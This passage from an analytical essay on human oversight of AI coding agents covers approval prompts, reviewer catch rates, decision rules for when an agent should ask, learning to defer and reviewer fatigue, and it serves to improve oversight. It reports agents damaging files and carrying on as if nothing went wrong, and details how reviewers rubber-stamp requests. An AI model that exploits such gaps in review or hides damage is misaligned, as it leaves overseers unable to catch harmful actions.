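Public reports can't show how often human review fails, because when a user refuses a bad deletion, there is no damage and usually no report. Agents were acting without approval in 28% of the reports, but a quarter of Claude Code sessions also start that way. The danger added by switching off the prompts can't be calculated from these reports without knowing how much work agents did in each mode and how risky it was. Mistakes by the model and weak safeguards in the surrounding software each contributed to more reports than user review did.

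### Code that looks fine

Some users skip individual approvals and check the finished work instead. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with 36 people who could program in Python. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed the supplied tests in two others. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the tests but broke one of the requirements. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

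Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, and from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers. Participants' confidence hardly varied. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at four or five out of five. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference to how many defects they fixed.

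Few participants had simply skipped the review:

| What participants did | Tasks with a silent defect (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without passing through all these stages. The largest drop between stages was from checking something to checking something relevant. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work would probably not have exposed this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the bill should then come to zero. In five tasks, participants produced evidence of the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

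People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the comparison makes slow reading look more useful than it is.

After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. Their success rate on silent defects then rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better aimed, though not more frequent. Practice may have helped as much as the feedback. A visible failure also seemed to make people briefly more alert. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so this result could easily change in a larger study.

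These participants had few interruptions and could take their time, yet they missed most of the defects. They needed a better idea of what could go wrong in each task, and fewer requests would not have helped them much.

### How developers describe their own reviewing

*Let the Agent Do It?* interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve them by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster. Another had worried about permissions at first but said the requests were so similar that "I stopped caring".

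These answers are hard to reconcile with a catch rate of 14% unless people overestimate their own care or read selectively, and both are likely. In the survey, 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. It is sensible to approve requests to read a file without much scrutiny and save attention for deletions. But this only works if people can recognise a risky request at a glance, and Anthropic's testers mostly failed to do so.

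How carefully people review an agent's work also depends on the stakes and the time available. About 70% of respondents oversee an agent more closely when the task is important or risky. One interviewee said that with three hours left before a deadline, they would test the result without reading anything and ship it if it worked.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them from a single company. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They listed things it must never delete, worked out a plan with it and split large jobs into pieces small enough to check. They reviewed the result afterwards but rarely watched the agent while it worked, perhaps because its tasks were small and soon finished.

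The developers took shortcuts when reviewing the agent's work. They relied on its plan and on passing tests, skimmed summaries for signs of trouble, and trusted the agent most where they knew least. One had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading lines that "looked legit". But another read and approved every line, because colleagues would make decisions based on that developer's understanding of the code.

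Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can check everything an agent does. That seems a fair description of the problem, but the shortcuts carry different risks. Trusting the tests is reasonable if somebody has checked that they cover the requirements. The silent defects in the Python experiment passed the tests, so a developer who relied on this shortcut would have missed them all.

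### From approving to watching

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used records from Claude Code to examine how oversight changes with experience. People who had used the agent fewer than 50 times let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions.

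Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a less favourable interpretation of the same data, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Interruptions nearly doubled, but experienced users still interrupted only about 9 turns in 100.

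The reasons for interrupting suggest that users were mostly steering the work. A model classified the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users stopped the agent because they had enough help already or wanted to do the next step themselves. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how many harmful actions people caught or missed.

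Experienced users might also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Someone who reaches 750 sessions within a few months is an unusually heavy user and may have worked this way from the start. Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

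Other evidence suggests that many developers who stop approving each action don't monitor the agent closely instead. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, but 52% said they check the result at the end, and 40% said they let the agent run with little active monitoring. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed seldom watched at all, although agents now take on longer tasks than they did in mid-2025, so there is more to watch.

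Watching also requires people to notice problems without a prompt, which they do poorly over long periods. Even an attentive user may be too late, because half of Claude Code's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, and a command can delete a folder in much less time than it takes to read the log. An interruption is most useful when the user can still undo the mistake. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the agent in the example would take about eight irreversible actions among its 1,000 a day, and a person who only watched would usually see them after they had happened.

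## How to decide whether one action is worth asking about

Somebody has to decide beforehand which of an agent's actions should wait for approval. Asking is worthwhile if the harm the reviewer is likely to prevent outweighs the cost of the request and of any good work the reviewer wrongly refuses. Six quantities are enough to compare them:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | Chance that the action is harmful |
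| L | Loss if a harmful action goes ahead |
| G | Value of the action if it is harmless |
| q | Reviewer's catch rate |
| f | Chance that the reviewer refuses a harmless action |
| c | Cost of asking, including the interruption |

If the agent acts without asking, the expected value is:

value of acting = (1 − p)G − pL

If it asks first, the reviewer allows a share 1 − f of harmless actions and a share 1 − q of harmful ones:

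value of asking = (1 − p)(1 − f)G − p(1 − q)L − c

Asking has the higher value when:

pqL > c + (1 − p)fG

The left side is the loss we can expect the reviewer to prevent. The right side is the burden of the request plus the good work we can expect wrong refusals to destroy.

Suppose a harmful action would cost $10,000 (L) and a request costs $2 (c), which is two and a half minutes of someone's time at $48 an hour. If the reviewer never refuses a harmless action, the agent should ask whenever the probability that the action is harmful (p) is greater than c ÷ (qL), where q is the share of harmful actions the reviewer catches. For a reviewer who catches 90% of them, that threshold is 0.022%, or about one in 4,500. For one who catches 13.6%, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, it is 0.147%, or about one in 680.

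Wrong refusals raise the threshold for asking. If harmless actions are worth $50 each and the more careful reviewer refuses 6% of them, roughly the rate in one of Yan's groups, each request costs about $3 in lost work on top of the $2. That reviewer's threshold rises from 0.022% to 0.056%.

### When the reviewer is unreliable

It makes sense to send fewer requests to a reviewer who misses more, because that reviewer would approve most of the harmful actions anyway, so each $2 request prevents less harm. For an action with a 1% chance of harm, the expected loss is $100. The careful reviewer prevents $90 of it and the unreliable one $13.60. Asking is worth the $2 in both cases, but the unreliable reviewer leaves $86.40 of expected loss.

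The inequality only compares asking with letting the agent act. A company can also block the action automatically, which forfeits the $50 but avoids the loss. If neither reviewer makes wrong refusals, the best choice depends on the chance of harm as follows:

| Reviewer's catch rate | Let the agent act | Ask | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Below 0.022% | 0.022% to 4.6% | Above 4.6% |
| 13.6% | Below 0.147% | 0.147% to 0.55% | Above 0.55% |

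The unreliable reviewer is worth asking only about actions within a narrow range of risk. If the risk is higher, the company needs a different safeguard, such as blocking the action or letting the agent try it on a copy of the data first.

These calculations treat the catch rate as fixed, although it may fall as requests accumulate.

### Actions that can be undone

Reversibility lowers L. If r is the chance that someone can repair the damage and R is the cost of the repair, the expected loss from a harmful action is:

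L = (1 − r) × permanent loss + r × R

Suppose deleting a folder would cost $10,000, but a backup restores it 95% of the time for $100. L falls to $595, which raises the threshold for asking the careful reviewer from 0.022% to 0.37%, and for the unreliable one from 0.147% to about 2.5%. In the agent example, where 0.5% of actions are harmful, an average action with this backup would still be worth showing to the careful reviewer but not to the unreliable one.

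A backup only helps if somebody notices the damage before the backup expires. In the public reports of agents damaging files, the agent usually carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, so designers shouldn't assume r is high just because an undo command exists.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an approval gate that sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. Fixed rules block the dangerous actions and allow the low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. Both criteria concern L, so the gate could still ask people to approve many actions that are almost certainly fine. For example, emailing an invoice is irreversible, but if the user has just checked the invoice and the address, an approval request would rarely catch a mistake.

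### Chow, Horvitz and the value of information

The rule has a long history in pattern recognition, where a program may decline to classify a difficult case. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, showed that the program should reject a case when the expected loss from classifying it exceeds the cost of rejecting it. If a misread digit on a cheque costs $10 and having a person read it costs $1, the program should hand over every digit it has more than a 10% chance of misreading. This is the inequality above with a perfect reviewer (q = 1 and f = 0), which leaves pL > c.

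Chow's rule requires a designer to state how bad a rejection is relative to an error, which is hard when an error can injure a patient and a rejection takes up a doctor's time. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) proved in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* that two alternatives lead to the same kind of strategy. The designer can set a maximum error rate and let the machine handle as many cases as possible within it, or set the share of cases the machine must handle and minimise its errors on them. Either way, the machine ranks cases by risk and hands over those above a cutoff.

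Decision theorists use a broader idea, the value of information, which Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply to AI agents in *Value of Information*. The value of a question is the expected value of the agent's best choice after hearing the answer, minus the expected value of its best choice now. The agent asks the question when this value exceeds the burden on the user. On this account, a question has no value if no answer would change what the agent does, even if the agent is very uncertain. A permission prompt also has no value if its reader approves everything.

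In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz used expected value to choose between acting, asking and doing nothing. The paper describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Each option had one value if the user did and another if not, and these values set two probability thresholds. LookOut did nothing below the lower threshold, asked between the two, and opened the calendar or drafted an appointment above the higher one.

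The thresholds can change with the situation. An unwanted action is more annoying when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should be more certain before it acts. Users could also set LookOut's thresholds themselves, which was reasonable because its worst mistake was opening an unwanted calendar window. But few people could judge intuitively whether an agent should ask at a 0.02% or a 0.2% chance of harm.

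### Learning which cases to hand over

Chow's rule treats every handover as equally costly, but people are better at some cases than others. In learning to defer, developers train a model to take this into account. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, train it to minimise the loss of the machine and the person together:

total loss = sum over all cases of [(1 − s) × machine's loss + s × (person's loss + cost of asking)]

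Here s is 1 if the machine defers and 0 if it decides the case. If the person's loss is the same in every case, this reduces to Chow's problem. Otherwise the machine should sometimes decide even when it is unsure. Madras and colleagues give the example of a melanoma without pigment, which a model might detect poorly. If the doctor detects it even less well, the model should decide.

A plain confidence threshold ignores this difference. Suppose an agent's actions are half deletions and half network requests, and a person has time to judge half of them:

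| | Machine judges correctly | Person judges correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Deletions | 80% | 95% |
| Network requests | 70% | 60% |

A confidence threshold would send the person the network requests, because the machine's confidence is lower for those. Together, the machine and the person would then be right 70% of the time, less often than the machine alone (75%) or the person alone (77.5%). Sending the person the deletions instead would raise their combined accuracy to 82.5%.

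In a study of liver scarring, *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model at diagnosing early scarring. A system that divided the cases between them reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 74% to 92%.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that if all errors are equally bad and asking has no drawbacks, the best rule is to defer whenever the person is at least as likely as the machine to be right. They train the classifier and the deferral rule together, rather than estimating the two probabilities separately, so that a model of limited capacity can concentrate on cases the person handles badly.

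They tested this on small photographs, with a simulated person whose answers came from real people's labels. Joint training got 96.3% of the images right, compared with 95.1% for separate estimates. But it also more than doubled the human work, sending the person 48% of the images instead of 21%. On a task of detecting hate speech, the two methods were about equally accurate.

To train such a system, developers need cases where they know both the right answer and the person's decision. An agent's approval log contains only the decisions. Estimating a reviewer's catch rate to within about ten percentage points takes roughly 100 known harmful actions, which the example agent would produce in 20 days. Separate estimates for ten equally common kinds of harm would take 200 days, and somebody would have to identify every harmful action the reviewer missed.

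Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to consult experts, who may be people or other models, less often during training. Standard training collects every expert's answer to every example. The paper's method consults at most one expert per example, and it matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% of the queries. But it assumes that the developer already knows the right answers, which for agents are scarcer than experts' answers.

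Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* that most of these methods also assume the person's accuracy never changes.

### Robots that ask when several options remain

Another approach does not need an exact probability of error. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) built a system called KnowNo for robots that plan with a language model. A robot might be told to put the bowl in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. The model proposes four next steps, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model scores all five. If only one option is plausible, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

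Conformal prediction sets the score a step needs to count as plausible. The researchers collected scenarios in which they knew the correct step, typically 400, and recorded the score the model gave it. For a 90% target, the cutoff is roughly the score that the correct step met or exceeded in 90% of those scenarios. If the cutoff is 0.15 and the plastic bowl scores 0.55 and the metal one 0.40, both are plausible, so the robot asks. If they score 0.92 and 0.05, only the plastic bowl is plausible, so the robot uses it.

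The correct step will then be among the remaining options in at least 90% of new scenarios. If the person always chooses correctly, the robot also succeeds at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the model's scores are poor measures of probability. A model that often gives the correct step a low score gets a lower cutoff, so more options remain and the robot asks more often. In the experiments, KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less help than the methods it was compared with.

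*INSIGHT* (2025), a later study of robots that request help, notes that the guarantee formally holds only if new scenarios come from the same distribution as the 400. The study also tests robots with unfamiliar objects and positions, where that condition is not met. A coding agent starting work on an unfamiliar project is in a similar position. The guaranteed success rate also depends on the person's accuracy. If the robot asks in half of all scenarios and the person answers 10% of those questions wrongly, the rate falls from 90% to 85%.

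A 20-step task would succeed only 36% of the time if each step had an independent 95% chance of being right. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole sequences of steps, using the lowest score that any correct step received. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that calibrating each step separately gives no guarantee for the whole task, and that an agent's actions change the situations it faces later.

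Even a valid guarantee may help little when harm is rare. The example agent is right 99.5% of the time without asking anyone, so it could meet a 99% target and still take all five harmful actions. KnowNo's conformal prediction also counts every failure equally, whether the robot picks the wrong spoon or puts metal in the microwave.

### Asking for permission and asking for information

KnowNo's robot asks because it can't determine which bowl the user means. A coding agent about to delete a folder may face no such ambiguity and need only a yes or no. The same calculation can show whether a request for information or a request for permission is worth making, but the values in it tend to be very different for the two kinds of request.

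*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent building a daily sales report that doesn't know which time zone defines a business day. Suppose the agent has a 30% chance of guessing wrong, redoing the report would cost $30, and asking the user costs $2. A correct answer saves an expected $9, so the agent should ask. If the user would notice the mistake at once and could fix it for $5, the answer saves an expected $1.50, which is less than the cost of asking, so the agent should guess.

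An agent may be 99% sure that it should delete a folder when a mistake would destroy $10,000 of work. The expected loss is $100, and asking a careful reviewer would prevent $90 of it. If the agent asked only when it was less than 90% sure, it would delete the folder without asking. It would still ask about something like an uncertain time zone, even when a mistake was easy to fix.

Dong and colleagues compared the value-of-information rule with confidence thresholds that they tuned by hand for each task and cost of asking. The tasks included guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease, choosing a flight and shopping online. The rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions without any tuning. A designer using thresholds would need to retune them whenever the task, the stakes or the cost of asking changed.

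An agent that lacks information can often look for it. In Wang and colleagues' model, each failed search makes it less likely that the answer is in the records. If there is a 50% chance that the records contain the answer, and each search finds it half the time when it is there, the first search has a 25% chance of success. If each search fails, the chance falls to 17% for the second, 10% for the third and 6% for the fourth. At some point, asking becomes a better choice than searching again. The agent may do better to ask early if it has other work to do while it waits, and it can withdraw the question if it finds the answer first.

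A question such as "Which time zone should I use?" is harder to answer by reflex than a permission prompt, because "yes" isn't an answer. But an agent only asks for information when it recognises that something is missing. If it is confident but wrong about which folder the user wants deleted, it won't ask. A permission rule that covers all deletions would still stop it, so better questions can't replace approval for dangerous actions.

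### Whether agents ask when they should

Current agents often fail to ask for missing information. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) tested several models on ambiguous questions, with another language model playing the user. An ordinary agent based on GPT-5.4-mini rarely asked for clarification, and asked very little once its reasoning effort was set above "low". Other reasoning models showed similar trends. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the models spend the extra reasoning on composing a better answer rather than considering whether they need more information. These were smaller models answering short questions, so the results may not apply to the strongest agents on long tasks.

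The subtitle of AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark that *READY or Not* (2026) cites, is "Reasoning LLMs fail on unanswerable questions", which seems to support this. But declining to answer is a different skill from asking a useful question.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also built an agent that simulates possible answers to a question and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the user's effort. They tested it on household cooking tasks in which a simulated user had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, with about a fifth as many questions. It also satisfied about six percentage points more of the preferences than an agent that always asked, so the number of questions is a poor measure of how well an agent clarifies a task.

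When the simulated user in the question-answering test could correct a wrong answer afterwards, this agent asked less and needed fewer questions and corrections in total than the other methods. A lower L has the same effect, because a mistake does less harm when it is easy to correct. Real users might not notice the mistake, though, and none took part in these tests.

### Estimating the chance of harm and the loss

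The inequality is only as reliable as the estimates of p and L, and the thresholds can be very low. To stop asking about a kind of action, a company might need to show that it causes harm less than 0.022% of the time. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 13,500 such actions in a row without harm. The example agent takes that many actions of all kinds in two weeks, but it might need years to make that many deletions of a rare kind. Somebody would also have to check that none of them had caused unnoticed harm.

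The agent's confidence is a doubtful substitute. If a model's stated confidence is 99%, the remaining 1% is 45 times the careful reviewer's threshold. Its confidence could settle such cases only if it could reliably distinguish 99.9% from 99.99%. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues note that the probabilities language models assign to text often change with irrelevant features such as typos and length.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule also fails to give the best balance of errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong. The paper proposes separate thresholds for different classes. An agent's designer could similarly set one threshold for deletions and another for emails, based on the record for each.

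A second opinion from another agent may add little. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* warns that agents that share an underlying model or earlier messages can make the same mistake and present it as a confident consensus.

Better estimates can reduce requests considerably. In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) added a measure of the model's uncertainty to a system that refers patients to doctors. For one condition, fluid around the lungs, the share of patients referred fell from 69% to 36% with the same diagnostic performance.

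The loss is also hard to estimate because an agent may not know whether a file is the only copy or whether customers depend on a server, and the user who does know may not have thought to mention it. A company can record such facts in advance, for example by marking which databases are live, so that the agent doesn't have to guess.

Many decisions don't require precise figures. An action with an estimated 1% chance of a $10,000 loss is worth showing to the careful reviewer even if the true chance is 20 times lower. Closer to the threshold, underestimating the danger can be much more expensive than overestimating it. A needless request costs about $2, plus any effect on the reviewer's attention. If an agent skips a request about an action with a 0.02% chance of harm because it estimates the loss at $10,000, when the true figure is $100,000, it saves $2 but gives up $18 of expected protection.

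## How to spend a limited budget of attention

The rule for a single action lets an agent ask whenever a request is worth more than the $2 it costs. But if more requests pass that test than a reviewer has time to read in a day, somebody has to choose among them.

A good way to choose is to rank requests by the expected loss that each minute of review prevents, then ask down the list until time runs out. In the notation for a single action:

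value per minute = [pqL − (1 − p)fG] ÷ minutes of review

Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of harmful actions, never refuses a harmless one, and has these four requests waiting:

| Request | Chance of harm | Loss if harmful | Expected loss prevented | Minutes to review | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a folder | 1% | $10,000 | $90 | 1 | $90 |
| Change a customer database | 2% | $20,000 | $360 | 10 | $36 |
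| Email a customer | 0.5% | $2,000 | $9 | 0.5 | $18 |
| Install a software package | 0.1% | $10,000 | $9 | 3 | $3 |

The database change is the most likely to do harm, but it comes second because it takes ten times as long to review as the folder deletion. With 11.5 minutes, the reviewer would get through everything except the software package.

The list can put requests in a poor order when one of them would use up most of the budget. With only ten minutes, the reviewer would start with the folder, have too little time left for the database change, and prevent $108 of losses by reviewing the three short requests. Reviewing only the database change would have prevented $360. This problem matters much less when a reviewer has hundreds of short requests a day.

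### The price of a minute

The cut-off on the list works as a price on attention. In the example, any price between $3 and $18 a minute selects the same three requests, because each is worth more than the price times the minutes it takes. Economists call this a shadow price, the value of having a little more of something scarce.

An extra minute of review can be worth far more than the reviewer's wage, which is 80 cents a minute at $48 an hour. If the last request that fits in the budget is regularly worth $18 a minute, the company would gain by paying for more review time. If everything worth asking about already fits, an extra minute is worth no more than the wage.

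A high price per request also changes how dangerous actions should be handled. For this reviewer, with a possible loss of $10,000 and harmless actions worth $50 each, a $2 request is worth making when the chance of harm is between 0.022% and 4.6%. If scarcity raises the cost of a request to $30, the range shrinks to between 0.33% and 1.9%. The agent should then act without asking when the chance of harm is below 0.33%, and the company should block actions above 1.9%, including those up to 4.6% that a less busy reviewer would have looked at.

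### Requests that arrive one at a time

An agent that needs an answer at ten in the morning can't wait to see how its request ranks against the afternoon's. Instead of ranking the full list, a company can set a threshold in advance for how much benefit a request must offer per minute of the reviewer's time. For example, it could look at last month's requests and find the threshold at which the requests that passed would have filled exactly the time its reviewer had.

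The price can then adjust during the day. *AFA-BANDIT* (2026), which concerns buying information about a series of cases on a fixed total budget, updates a price after each case to correct for overspending or underspending. A simple version for an agent would be:

new price = old price + step × (minutes just spent − minutes allowed per action)

The price never goes below zero. Suppose the reviewer has 60 minutes for the agent's 1,000 actions, or 0.06 minutes per action, and the step is $2. A half-minute request raises the price of a minute by 88 cents, and each action taken without review lowers it by 12 cents. The price therefore holds steady when the agent asks about 120 of the 1,000 actions, and those half-minute requests fill the reviewer's hour.

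Spreading a reviewer's time evenly wastes some of it if most of the risky work happens in the morning. *Plan-Driven Adaptive Bidding for First-Price Auctions with Budget Constraints under Nonstationarity* (2025) deals with a similar problem in advertising, where a bidder has to make a campaign budget last. It replaces a constant allowance with a forecast of how much to spend at each point. A company could plan to use most of the reviewer's time before noon, though a bad forecast would cause its own losses.

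According to *Single-Sample and Robust Online Resource Allocation* (2025), if an adversary chooses the requests, no rule for deciding which ones to review can guarantee more than about B/n of what perfect hindsight would achieve, where B is the budget and n is the number of requests. With 120 reviews for 1,000 requests, that is roughly 12%. A reviewer with time for one more request may review a moderately risky action and miss a worse one later, or wait for a worse one that never comes. Ordinary work is more regular than this, so past requests are a useful guide, but they become less useful when a company changes its model or gives the agent a new kind of task.

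### Several agents waiting for one person

When agents pause for an answer, the order of their questions matters too. Wang and colleagues prove that no ranking that scores each agent's question independently of the others is always optimal.

Suppose a person can answer one question an hour. Agent A can work for two hours without an answer, after which each hour of waiting costs $10. Agent B can work for only one hour, after which each hour of waiting costs $3. The person should answer B first and then A, so that neither has to wait. But if a third agent, C, has the same time limit and waiting cost as A, then A should come before B. Answering B first would leave either A or C waiting for an hour, at a cost of $10, while answering A and C first would leave B waiting for two hours, at a cost of $6.

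Wang and colleagues' solution estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other by sharing the person's attention, which they call the "pairwise price of shared attention". In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, this method came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average. It reduced costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules for when to ask. The model assumes that the person answers every question correctly, however many there are, so it accounts for delay but not for fatigue.

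### Fraud reviewers with daily limits

A company with several reviewers also has to decide who sees each case. Most early methods for learning to defer ignored how many cases each reviewer could handle, so a reviewer who was better than the others at everything would get every case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) introduced DeCCaF, which gives each reviewer a maximum number of cases per batch, such as a day's work. It estimates how likely each reviewer is to judge each case correctly, then assigns the whole batch at once.

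The advantage of assigning cases together is easy to see with two reviewers who can each take one case:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's chance of being right | 95% | 90% |
| Ben's chance of being right | 90% | 60% |

If the company assigns the cases in order, Ann gets case 1 because she is slightly better at it, and Ben gets case 2. On average, they get 1.55 of the two cases right. Swapping the cases raises this to 1.8.

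Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on simulated bank account applications, about 1% of which were fraudulent, with a classifier and nine simulated fraud analysts. They report that it reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. In five of six scenarios, it clearly beat a method that took cases in turn and gave each one to the best reviewer who still had capacity. In the sixth, it did no better than assigning cases at random.

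If the method gives the hardest cases to the best analyst, that analyst's error rate will look unfairly high. Alves and colleagues suggest regularly giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison and show whether anyone's accuracy had changed.

The simulated analysts in DeCCaF's experiments were more error-prone on some cases than on others, but their error rate did not depend on how many cases they had already reviewed. Assigning a reviewer fewer cases than their limit therefore has no benefit in DeCCaF. Later work drops the assumption that workload doesn't affect accuracy, and the best number of requests can then be well below what the reviewer has time for.

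### When care falls with load

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that if the amount of human attention is fixed, spreading it over every case reduces the scrutiny each one gets. Suppose the company in the agent example can rank the day's 1,000 actions by risk and choose how many to show its reviewer. The catch rates below are invented:

| Riskiest actions shown | Harmful actions among them | Catch rate | Harmful actions stopped | Stopped if the catch rate stayed at 80% |
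|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 80% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 104 | 4.5 | 50% | 2.25 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 15% | 0.75 | 4 |

With these catch rates, showing the reviewer every request stops by far the least harm, and showing 20 requests stops slightly more than showing 104. Showing 104 would be better than showing 20 if the reviewer still caught 54% with 104 requests. Showing everything would stop the most harm if the reviewer's care did not fall as the number of requests grew.

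The best number may also lie between the rows. The company should keep adding requests until the gain from one more equals the loss of care on all the others:

catch rate × chance that the next action is harmful = fall in catch rate × harmful actions already on the list

Suppose the catch rate and the number of harmful actions on the list both change linearly between 20 and 104 requests. At 48 requests, the list includes 3.5 harmful actions and the reviewer catches 70% of them, which stops 2.45 a day. The next action has a 1.8% chance of being harmful, so showing it stops an extra 0.0125 harmful actions on average. It also lowers the catch rate by 0.36 percentage points, so the reviewer misses another 0.0125 of the 3.5 already on the list. Beyond this point, each extra request causes the reviewer to miss more harmful actions than it helps stop.

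This loss of care can cost much more than the reviewer's time. If a harmful action costs $10,000, one more request costs $125 in lost care and $2 in time. Even blocking the action would cost less, since a harmless action is worth only $50. If attention really falls this steeply, a company that counted only the reviewer's time would ask far too often.

### FALCON and the fatigue curve

Zhang and colleagues built a system called FALCON that decides whether to send each case to a human reviewer or leave it to an AI model, based on the case itself and the number of cases the reviewer has already judged in the session. Each case it sends raises that number, which affects the value of sending the next one. The system might send a hard case to a fresh reviewer but leave an equally hard one to the model late in the session.

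The simulated person first warms up and then tires. If n is the number of cases the person has judged, accuracy during the warm-up is:

accuracy = start + (peak − start) × (n ÷ n at the peak)²

After the peak, it follows an S-shaped decline:

accuracy = floor + (peak − floor) ÷ [1 + e^(k(n − m))]

Here k is the steepness of the decline and m is the number of cases at which accuracy is halfway between peak and floor. With one of the paper's example settings and a session of 200 cases, accuracy starts at 90%, reaches almost 100% after ten cases, then falls to 85% after 75 cases and 72% after 100.

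During training, FALCON has a lower and an upper limit on the share of cases it sends to the person. If it sends too many, a penalty on asking grows until it sends fewer. If it sends too few, a second penalty pushes it to ask more. Zhang and colleagues set the limits at 55% and 65% so that the AI model would decide about 40% of cases. The lower limit might also help keep a reviewer in practice, although the simulation doesn't include skill loss from disuse.

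They compared FALCON with four earlier methods on four sets of images, including photographs of everyday objects and slides of colon tissue. Averaged over all ways of dividing the work between person and model, its accuracy was 0.9 to 3 percentage points higher than that of the best alternative. The advantage depended on how quickly the person tired. With each method trained for the particular fatigue pattern, the advantage on the everyday objects was 0.8 points when the person stayed accurate and 5 points when the person's accuracy fell quickly.

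Zhang and colleagues also simulated a decline in performance taken from a 1997 mammography study, in which readers' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON again did best, but the test still used a simulated person. The choice of study matters because the much larger English study of mammogram readers found no such fall in detection.

The simulation leaves out differences in how tiring cases are and any recovery during a session, both of which would matter for a person reviewing an agent's actions. FALCON also aims for the most correct decisions, which suits image tasks but not catching rare harmful actions. For that, it would have to count a missed harmful action as much worse than a wrong refusal.

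### Turan's simulation of an agent's reviewer

Turan applied the same idea to 125 actions by a coding agent, chosen to include many hard cases. A language model, helped by fixed rules, gave each action a risk score, and the guard escalated those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action depended on the number of earlier reviews, n, and a capacity, C:

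reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (n − C), but never above 100% or below 20%

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, is 70% reliable after 40, and reaches the 20% floor after 65. Turan varied the threshold and found the share of actions to escalate that let the least danger through:

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the guard escalates everything |
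|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

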